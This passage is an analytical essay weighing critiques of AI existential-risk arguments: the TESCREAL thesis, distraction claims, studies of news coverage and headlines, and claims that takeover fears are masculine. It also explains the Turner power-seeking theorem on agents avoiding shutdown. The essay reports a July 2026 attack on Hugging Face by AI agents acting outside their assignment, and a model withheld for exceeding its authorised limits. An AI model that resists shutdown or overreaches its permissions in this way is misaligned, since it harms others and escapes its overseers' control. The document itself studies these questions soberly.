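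James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied for the transhumanists in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". The charge of "conspiracy theory" is too harsh, because Gebru and Torres describe people who openly attended the same conferences and funded one another, which requires no secret plot. The essay's defence of left-wing futurism is more useful. Hughes and Sennesh discussed it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), where the questions included the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative would look like. The scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal imagined redesigned bodies and minds in the 1920s, and both became prominent communists. If transhumanism has socialist ancestors as well as eugenicist ones, we can't infer from its ancestry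 what politics it must have now.

*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to Gebru and Torres's genealogy with a genealogy of their own rhetoric, which it traces to twentieth-century debates about determinism and Christian beliefs about the end of history. Even if this is correct, it doesn't refute their argument, just as tracing Bostrom's ideas to Galton doesn't refute Bostrom's.

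### Which beliefs the history could undermine

To debunk the fear of AI, the TESCREAL thesis would have to explain why people would be afraid whether or not the danger was real. It struggles to do this because the bundle includes people who are not afraid. Torres told Truthdig that it contains two schools, accelerationists and doomers, who imagine much the same technological paradise and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. A background both schools share can't explain why only one is frightened. Yudkowsky belonged to these circles both when he was hopeful about the singularity and when he became anxious about it in the early 2000s.

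The thesis better explains the beliefs the two schools share, such as that AGI is coming soon and that a posthuman future would be wonderful. Someone who held either belief mainly because confident people in Silicon Valley did should become less sure of it. The belief that AGI is coming soon overlaps with premise 1, although the believers' money makes that premise more likely to be true, as with O'Neil's rich futurists.

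Gebru's account of Musk supports premise 5 in the same way as Hoffman's example of OpenAI. She says he warns of an apocalypse whenever a company he doesn't control seems to be getting ahead. He helped found OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and he announced his own AI company soon after signing a letter that called for a pause. *Whose Safety?* argues more generally that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to develop AGI first.

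The thesis is harder to apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle, and Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest either man in superintelligence. Gebru suggests that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and notes that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. She also wonders whether some scientists want to feel important.

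Tegmark's influence might partly explain Bengio's belief, but Gebru's evidence for this is much weaker than her evidence about Bostrom. Hinton and Bengio both said in 2023 that they had changed their minds because of how fast language models were progressing. Hearing an argument from an interested party doesn't make a person's later judgement worthless. A doctor may first learn of a drug's side effect from a campaigner and then find it in her own patients' records. To debunk Bengio's belief, Gebru would need to show that he accepted Tegmark's conclusion without checking it, or would have accepted it whatever he found.

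Her own example suggests that background doesn't determine a researcher's view of existential risk. Bengio's brother, who was her manager, holds the opposite view to Bengio's. Kyunghyun Cho, a former postdoctoral researcher under Bengio, blames effective altruism for spreading the fear. Because people with much the same training disagree about the same technology, a defender of the AI risk argument can't settle it by naming two famous converts either.

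A more useful question is what each witness is in a position to know. Hinton and Bengio understand how neural networks learn, so their opinions on premise 3 are valuable. Premise 5 depends on whether companies will listen when employees say something is wrong, and Gebru's experience at Google may be worth as much as theirs on that question.

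## Whether talk of extinction distorts public debate (2024–2025)

Gebru and Torres asked where the fear of AI came from. Other critics say that when ministers and chief executives talk publicly about extinction, they mislead people, draw attention away from those whom AI already harms, and help the companies that build it. These objections are mostly about the effects of such talk, but two groups of researchers also tried to assess the argument itself. One used a theory of honest argument from the Frankfurt School, and the other read 81 academic papers.

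### Habermas's four claims

Jürgen Habermas thought that anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is comprehensible, true (what it assumes about the world is correct), sincere (the speaker means it) and right (it fits norms that apply to the people involved). A listener can challenge any of these claims. Habermas calls it communicative action when speakers try to reach agreement by giving reasons that others can examine, and strategic action when they try to get their way through bargaining, hidden agendas or authority.

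Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, applied this scheme to what they call the Existential Threat Argument, the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls it. They tested the argument for truth, sincerity and rightness, but not comprehensibility.

They picked examples instead of assembling a set of texts and coding them. Their examples include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, public statements by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and speeches and strategy papers from the British government. They acknowledge that they did not analyse all the public arguments. Examples chosen this way can show that some speakers have doubtful motives, but not how many do.

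### A minister's speech at the United Nations

Their fullest example is a September 2023 speech to the UN General Assembly by Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister. Dowden said the warnings about AI were not science fiction. He quoted a statement by hundreds of experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and said governments would ignore this "expert consensus" at their citizens' peril.

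One of the two factual claims in the passage is that experts agree. Westerstrand and her colleagues answer that Dowden left out a large body of opposing work, and they are right. Hundreds of signatures show that many experts are worried, but they don't show how many disagree.

The critics reject the other claim, that AI could cause extinction, because they think the idea of an intelligent machine rests on a confusion. They call it the "mereological fallacy", a term they borrow from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker for the mistake of explaining a whole entirely by its parts. On this view, people see and think, but it makes no sense to say that their brains do. The critics think that explaining intelligence by its parts and then rebuilding it in a machine is as hopeless as explaining the 2008 financial crisis by describing particles.

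This is an objection to premise 1, but it doesn't affect Carlsmith's version, which requires machines to outperform people at tasks such as hacking and strategy, whether or not anyone would say they think. Builders also don't need a complete physical explanation of what they build. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. The objection also seems to belong under comprehensibility, the claim the study leaves out. If "intelligent machine" is a confused phrase, Dowden's warning is meaningless rather than false, and he could fix it by listing the tasks that worry him.

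Westerstrand and colleagues think it prudent to doubt that Dowden was mainly concerned with public safety. They point out that the government wanted Britain to be an "AI superpower". It had quietly closed its independent advisory board on AI ethics and put a technology investor in charge of a new AI taskforce. Dowden described AI development as a global race that had already started. These facts suggest mixed motives, but a minister can want AI companies to come to Britain and also fear what they might build. The critics concede that they cannot know what speakers think and that some people who warn of extinction believe what they say.

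On rightness, they object that the argument relies on Western ideas of individual freedom and on longtermism, although people in the Global South label the data and live with the results. In October 2023, 122 non-governmental organisations made a more concrete version of this complaint. They wrote to the prime minister that industry dominated the debate and that the government was neglecting the people these organisations represented. That was a good reason to invite more people to the British summit on AI safety. The objection about longtermism doesn't apply to Dowden's passage, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

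The study concludes that the argument fails all three tests. In Dowden's case, the tests show that he exaggerated the agreement among experts, may have had other motives, and spoke for a process that left people out. They do not show that he was wrong about the danger, and Habermas's scheme is useful here because it separates these questions.

The study also says that AI, like other material objects, can't pose an existential risk by itself because human politics and law firmly control technology. The July 2026 attack makes this harder to believe because, unlike any atomic bomb so far, AI agents took part in something outside their assignment.

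### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read more of the academic literature than any other critic here. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI. The search returned 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They judged 110 of these relevant and, after reading them in full, kept the 81 that met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81, using a shared list of questions about how the papers define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what they say about the conditions AI needs to develop.

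They think much of this literature relies on assumptions that its authors do not support:

- **Machines will become conscious.** A considerable share of the papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality.
- **Winning games shows general ability.** Authors point to chess, Go and standard tests, and infer that machines are overtaking people in general.
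- **Someone can calculate when it will happen.** Several papers cite a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Another paper puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%.
- **Progress may suddenly run out of control.** Some authors expect AI to improve itself so quickly that people will have almost no time to react.
- **AI develops on its own.** Almost none of the papers discuss chips, electricity, investment or politics.

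The first assumption is easy to find in the papers, but a defender can readily give it up because none of the five premises requires a machine to be conscious. The criticism of the second assumption is fair when applied to some arguments for premise 1, and it resembles Attard-Frost's warning about intelligence tests.

Bareis and colleagues argue that a numerical probability makes its author look like an expert and makes action seem necessary. That can happen, but leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement of likelihood. The reviewers say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, then conclude that they are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. That conclusion is also an estimate of probability, but without a number readers can't tell how low it is.

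On sudden progress, the reviewers draw on David Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis, a paper in their own collection. Thorstad points to slowing improvement in computer hardware and falling research productivity, and says that claims of sustained explosive growth need extraordinary evidence. If he is right, premise 5 becomes less likely, because people would have longer to notice a problem. But the AI risk argument doesn't depend on explosive growth, since systems could reach a dangerous level of ability over ten years of ordinary progress.

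The reviewers' best complaint is about missing conditions. People will build very capable systems only if they can get the chips, power and money, so a shortage of any of these bears on premise 1. Politics also bears on premise 5, though not always in the direction the reviewers suggest. Conflict between states over chips, which they mention as a limit on AI, might slow development, but it might also make a government less willing to switch off a dangerous system that its rival would copy.

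### How fairly the review treats the argument

The reviewers reported disagreement. Their examples include a paper arguing that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe and one that dismisses longtermism as "utter folly". They also published the list of papers so others can check their reading.

However, they describe their findings with words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" and give no counts. A reader can't tell whether 15 or 50 of the 81 papers depend on machine consciousness, which matters a good deal for the verdict on the field. Two people read each paper against a shared set of questions, so counting would have been fairly easy.

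The larger problem is that the review does not address the reasons a capable machine might seek power. It mentions wrongly specified rewards and wrongly generalised goals, the core of premise 3, only when summarising another paper's claim that language agents might help with them. It does not assess instrumental convergence at all, and it cites neither Carlsmith's report nor Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its useful objections apply only to some arguments for premises 1 and 5.

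Some of this follows from their method. They chose indexed journals because they expected them to have strict standards, but that leaves out books such as Bostrom's and much technical work on AI, which often appears in preprints or conference papers. They acknowledge that the databases do not cover all scientific views. They also complain that their collection contains little critical and interdisciplinary work, which is partly to be expected from a search for papers that focus on existential risk.

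The review also misdescribes several people. It attributes a single view to Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the basis of a book that records a debate between them, in which Hanson doubted that a single system would suddenly leap ahead. It credits Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, although Andreessen complains that fear of AI will delay technology that saves lives. And it says longtermists consider possible future people more valuable than living ones, when they usually claim only that there could be far more of them. These mistakes make the people who fear AI and the people who want to build it faster look like one group. Brennan had made the same complaint about the TESCREAL thesis.

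### Who benefits from the prophecy

The claim that fear of extinction is a distraction became prominent in 2023. In an editorial that year, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the journal called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives a longer version in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for *Noema*. He thinks the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and that the warnings help them in several ways. A company that presents itself as humanity's guardian can ask for enormous investment and argue that nobody else is responsible enough to do the work. Its safety team gives it moral cover. The threat of extinction makes ordinary regulation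 look trivial and, as in Hao's account, becomes a reason to hurry.

Handheld devices direct Amazon warehouse workers and time their breaks. O'Sullivan also mentions content moderators, like the Kenyan workers in Hao's book, and the air pollution that Musk's AI company produces in a mostly Black, working-class community in Memphis. He says that attention, money and law are moving away from such people and towards systems that don't exist. He doesn't think this is an accident, and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power".

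He grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and he objects mainly to how those ideas are used in politics and business. His proposals include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction also want these measures.

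One of his examples supports premise 5. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit rather than saving humanity. If so, an arrangement meant to restrain a company building advanced AI failed the first time anyone used it, and the next one may fail too.

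The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the fear of superintelligent machines to fiction, especially Stanley Kubrick's films. Kubrick consulted computer scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the film then influenced AI research. By the time he was working on *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, he was treating the idea as fiction again, in a dark fairy tale about a corporation. Heffernan thinks that people in the industry who take such stories literally are displacing guilt. In her view, they cannot admit responsibility for the environmental and social damage their resource-hungry business does, so they fear autonomous machines instead.

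This debunking argument could be tested. If it is right, people in the industry who fear extinction should be less willing than their colleagues to acknowledge the industry's environmental harm. Heffernan's account of two films doesn't show that they are. Those films may explain why people picture AI as a calm voice refusing to open a door, but Carlsmith's case for premise 4 doesn't depend on the films.

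### What headlines did to 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. They recruited different participants for each: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people, half of them British, in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

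In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

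The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that adjustment, they could expect three or four to pass the usual test by chance even if none were true.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
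| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe. If they affected worry about present harms at all, they mostly increased it. The exception was the impact rating in May, which fell by 0.42 and narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). Distraction would produce such a fall, so the result should not be ignored, but the larger study in June did not find one. Respondents in every group of the June study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

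Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms, even though existential risks include disasters that could kill everyone. Perhaps many outcomes got the highest possible score, or people find extinction hard to rate. Either way, the impact scores are probably the least informative of the three.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing as campaigners for AI governance, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If they are right, warnings of extinction compete rather weakly with these subjects for the public's attention.

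The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the findings of Hoes and Gilardi by treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines. A person can rate two risks higher at once, but a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a newspaper with one technology reporter, can't give both more attention in the same way. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, leaving open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

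### Money and law

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of those open questions. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer, but the paper sets out its argument in steps that readers can check.

They reconstruct the critics' case from newspapers, blogs and the *Nature* editorial. According to this case, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems, all of which distracts from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from present problems.

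Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains this at least as well as talk of extinction does, and could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but rich industries generally achieve this, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. Exaggerating a product's danger would be a strange and risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters usually want more of it.

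O'Sullivan and Swoboda's group draw opposite conclusions from President Biden's executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite its coverage of bias, fraud and lost jobs as evidence against the distraction claim. O'Sullivan accepts that the order mentioned civil rights and labour, but says it kept its strongest duties for developers of the largest models, who had to give the government technical information and meet safety limits. His test is better, because a law can mention a problem without doing much about it. But he doesn't show that warehouse workers would have received stronger protection if nobody had been worried about extinction. American workers had weak protection against software monitoring long before the order, and companies had their own reasons to keep it that way.

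California is a harder case for the critics. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. According to Bareis and his colleagues, the vetoed bill would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. Newsom was concerned that it would burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Talk of catastrophe had led to a bill that would make large technology companies liable, which would be strange if such talk were simply their tool.

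The effect on funding is less certain. O'Sullivan says that wealthy effective altruists have paid for research on AI safety, and that young researchers follow the funding. Swoboda's group reply that organisations working on AI ethics have kept their funding and that public interest in the subject has not fallen, but their only evidence is a blog post from 2023. Neither side compares grants over time. A later study of 69,290 papers measures how fast safety research has grown relative to ethics, but growth alone would not show whether safety had taken resources from ethics. A donor who gives a million dollars to prevent extinction takes nothing from warehouse workers if she would otherwise have spent the money on herself, but a university that fills its only post in AI policy with a specialist in superintelligence cannot also give it to someone who studies those workers.

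Swoboda and his colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive text from training data might help people now while doing little to prevent an AI takeover. The charge of distraction is therefore probably true of only some decisions, and the critics would be more persuasive if they identified which ones.

### When the companies stopped

O'Sullivan calls the safety work of Anthropic and its rivals "elaborate safety theatre". If that is right, companies should talk about danger as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. Their conduct in 2026 is some evidence against this. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to the Axios report "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). Anthropic said in a post that month, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that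 it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had withheld a model planned for public release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

Delays like these cost more than a speech about extinction, but a company might also pause because it feared lawsuits after its agents had broken into another firm's systems. An investor might also see a model too dangerous to release as a sign that the company is ahead. The pauses count against the claim that safety work is all theatre, but they don't show that concern for humanity was the main motive. O'Sullivan's complaint about democracy still applies, because the companies themselves decided when to stop.

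The pauses also matter for premise 5. Some critics argue that people will have several chances to intervene before AI becomes uncontrollable. Swoboda and colleagues answered that no leading laboratory had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, so there was little reason to expect restraint when the stakes were higher. The events of 2026 show that laboratories can stop for a few weeks after their own systems have done visible damage. Stopping would be harder if a system gave no such warning or a rival kept going.

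## Whether fear of an AI takeover is masculine (2024–2025)

Several writers have described the fear of an AI takeover as masculine. In their view, men used to a world where the strong dominate the weak expect a powerful machine to dominate them. The 2018 hoax paper made this claim too, but others have made it sincerely.

The claim that fear of an AI takeover is masculine could mean that men do most of the talking about a takeover, or that men fear one more than women do. It could also mean that the fear depends on a mistaken idea of how minds work, based on how men behave. Only the last version would be an objection to premise 4, that power is useful for most goals.

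### Five newspaper articles

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) studied how British newspapers covered existential risk from AI in the six months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. A keyword search of a newspaper database returned 423 articles. She removed those not really about the subject, which left 196 from 33 newspapers. Most of these articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

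She chose five articles for close reading, stopping when further ones seemed to add nothing new. Her method, critical discourse analysis, comes from the linguist Norman Fairclough. The analyst describes the wording of a text, considers who produced it and for whom, and relates it to the wider distribution of power.

One of the five was a long Daily Mail feature that included the question "Are we creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us?" Another was a Guardian essay that dismissed talk of extinction as silly and distracting. Horváthová found that the articles spent little time on how AI might cause extinction. They typically quoted famous people such as Musk, Altman or Hinton, then moved on to jobs, China or disinformation. They also tended to describe AI as if it developed by itself, which she thinks makes companies' decisions look like natural events.

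Near the end, Horváthová reports that all the sources in the five articles were men from the global north, and that one of the few women who appeared was there because someone had misused her picture. Horváthová connects this with the sociologist Judy Wajcman's argument that technology is an important source of male power.

This is evidence about whom journalists quote. Five articles are too few to show what proportion of the sources in British coverage were men, although she could have counted the sources in all 196. Even a full count would not link masculinity to fear in particular, because men also wrote the reassuring articles in her sample. The novelist Stephen Marche wrote the Guardian essay, and two male professors at Oxford argued in The Times that humans were still in control.

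Horváthová acknowledges that five articles do not cover the full range of opinion. She also discloses that she is left-wing and had opposed this kind of talk before she began.

She traces the fear partly to science fiction, which she describes as a predominantly male genre, and says the debate is in the grip of what Isaac Asimov called the Frankenstein complex, though a woman wrote *Frankenstein*. The dissertation also wrongly calls Nick Bostrom the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark founded with four other people, two of them women. One of the women, Victoria Krakovna, later co-wrote a paper on why AI systems might seek power.

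### Pinker and the alpha male

*The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, an April 2023 column in DAME magazine, argues that the men who want to pause AI and the men who want to speed it up both assume people must either conquer AI or give in to it. The column sums up their attitude as "Control, never cooperate."

One of its main examples is the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, whose signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". But the control in that sentence is people's control over their own society. Someone can want that without wanting to rule anyone else, as people in colonised countries did when they demanded independence. The column's complaint that commentators neglect exploited workers, energy use and biased software is more convincing, but it is an objection to the scope of the debate.

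Steven Pinker had made a similar claim eight years earlier, without using feminist theory, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He argued that the desire to dominate is not part of intelligence, and that some humans have it because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

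Pinker and feminist critics may agree that fear of an AI takeover is a projection, but they often explain male domination differently. If domination comes from evolution, a machine that didn't evolve has no particular reason to seek it. But if societies teach men to dominate, a language model might learn it too, because it is trained on what people have written, including a great deal by and about men who wanted power. The social explanation therefore gives some reason to worry about a takeover, even if the people who first worried about it were projecting.

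Pinker's main argument is that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom makes the same point in his orthogonality thesis, and it is one of his reasons for worrying. They disagree about whether a machine must desire power for its own sake to seek it. A machine could seek power as a means to another goal, just as people buy train tickets to get somewhere.

Pinker considered a version of this reply, in which an AI might be so good at pursuing one goal, such as obtaining energy, that it ignored others, such as human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for cars and table saws, and that progress was slow enough for people to correct mistakes along the way. His answer is an objection to premise 5 and has nothing to do with male psychology.

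Progress has been faster than he expected. He was partly right about correction, since OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the safeguards had not prevented the attack.

### Four possible outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to work out mathematically whether machines would seek power, without assuming that they are like humans. It cites Pinker among those who suspect that the fear of machines seeking power comes from treating them as human.

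They study an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent earns a reward that depends on that state and chooses an action that takes it to another. The reward function lists the reward for every state and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which is permanent, or stay on and then choose one of three other permanent outcomes. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the final outcome matters. The four outcomes, Off, A, B and C, have rewards of 9, 5, 4 and 1 in some order.

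There are 24 possible orders. In six of them Off gets the 9, and the agent does best by shutting down. In the other 18, A, B or C gets the 9, and the agent does best by staying on. So it should avoid shutdown in three cases out of four.

Any four different rewards give the same result. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, with no chance of a tie, the probability that the agent does best by staying on is also three in four. With 99 outcomes besides Off, it would be 99 in 100.

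Staying on lets the agent reach more of the places where the best reward might be. This calculation doesn't involve pride, fear or a wish to dominate, and the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake. The rewards could represent making money or nursing the sick.

Turner and colleagues prove more general results. Roughly, suppose two choices lead to sets of long-run possibilities that don't overlap. If one set contains a match for everything in the other, plus some extra possibilities, the choice that leads to it is better for most ways of assigning rewards. Their examples include Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost on the left is about to kill the player, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible outcomes. It is therefore better not to go left for most ways of assigning rewards.

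They also give a formula for the power that an agent has in a state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more the agent cares about later rewards.
- V\*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can earn from s onwards if it always acts optimally, with later rewards counting for less.
- R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
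- E means the average over the reward functions that the agent might have.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. An agent that can choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards.

The formula's definition of power does not by itself imply that agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, one route gives access to three outcomes and another to two of the same three. The first route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is the better choice for only a third of possible goals and a detour for the rest. The general result doesn't cover this case because the two routes lead to some of the same outcomes.

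### Options and power over people

The theorem is evidence against the broadest form of the projection claim, because the tendency to avoid shutdown follows without assuming a human psychology, male or female. But it doesn't establish premise 4 for real AI systems. Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorem is about optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner later came to think the focus on optimal policies was misleading.

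The theorem also treats every assignment of rewards as equally important, but developers do not assign rewards at random. If they deliberately give Off the 9, the agent will shut down. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that people need to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make. A calculation that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Premise 4 therefore needs support here from premise 3, which concerns whether designers can reliably give a system the goals they intend.

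Thorstad's most useful distinction concerns how far an agent will go. He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will seek power.
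3. Many intelligent agents will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose its own.

The AI risk argument depends on something like the third claim, at least for the systems people actually build. The theorem mostly concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet understand when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

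Feminist philosophers often distinguish power *to* do things from power *over* other people. An AI takeover requires power over people, but POWER in the formula is only power to do things, which an agent can gain without ruling anybody, for example by learning a language or earning money.

An agent's power to do things may require power over people if those people can switch it off or own what it needs. But Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

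A critic who thinks the fear is masculine should therefore examine the step from having options to ruling people. She might argue that men who grew up competing with each other see people as obstacles and overlook what a machine could gain by cooperating. DAME's complaint about cooperation could become a premise objection if someone showed that cooperation would usually serve a machine better than control. That is plausible while machines need people to run power stations and make chips, but less so once machines can do these things themselves.

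Thorstad also raises an objection he calls the wise fool problem. Formal models often assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity, but describe it with simple methods that psychologists would consider inadequate for a human mind. He points out that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should assume that a much more capable one would fail to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong.

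He is right that this has to be argued, but a system can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. The agents that joined the July 2026 attack, for example, recognised that it was outside their assignment.

### Are men more worried?

The Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that men were more optimistic than women about AI in general, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of a takeover were masculine in the sense that men feel it more. Among the American public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the AI experts surveyed, the figures were 63% of men and 36% of women.

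Pew's figures are evidence against the idea that men are anxious about AI and women are not. But they don't show that women are more afraid than men of machines seizing power, because Pew didn't ask about a takeover, and women may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or sexual images made with AI.

Most people who work on AI safety are men, which is a reason to ask who chose the field's problems and whose experience it leaves out. But it is weak evidence that fear of a takeover is masculine, because most AI researchers who dismiss the danger are men too. O'Neil even thought there were more women among people who feared a singularity than among those who welcomed one.

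*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence about what divides people with opposite views of the danger. The study used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and sorted the premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. Of the interviews' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

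People disagreed about existential risk mainly because they made different forecasts and different claims about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Both are men, so masculinity alone cannot explain why one is much more worried than the other.

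Someone who thinks the fear is a projection could answer that masculinity influences forecasts without appearing in them, and the study can't rule this out. Koçak and colleagues tried to reconstruct premises that speakers left unstated, but they say that people's arguments may differ from the reasoning that led to their beliefs. A better test would compare men and women with similar technical knowledge and ask them specifically about AI taking power.

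### Hinton's maternal machines

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like "maternal instincts". He doubted that people could keep a more intelligent machine submissive, because almost any capable agent will try to survive and gain more control. A baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine.

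Hinton's image is feminine, but he accepts premise 4 completely. He expects AI to acquire power and hopes that it will care about people when it does. That makes premise 3 even more important, because a system that scores well on tests of caring may really care, or may only have learned what looks like caring to the tester.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection makes sense, because a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives. Children also grow up, and good mothers help them become independent. If people stayed in the position of babies forever, they would survive, but their situation would be close to the permanent disempowerment described in the AI risk argument.

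The word "instincts" also fits badly with some feminist work on motherhood. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick argued that mothering is a kind of work, and that people who do it, men included, learn particular ways of thinking from it. She also discussed mothers' temptation to control their children too much. If she is right, Hinton cannot assume that a maternal machine would rule gently. But her account is slightly encouraging for his project, because machines also learn by practice.

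### Carlsmith on gentleness and control

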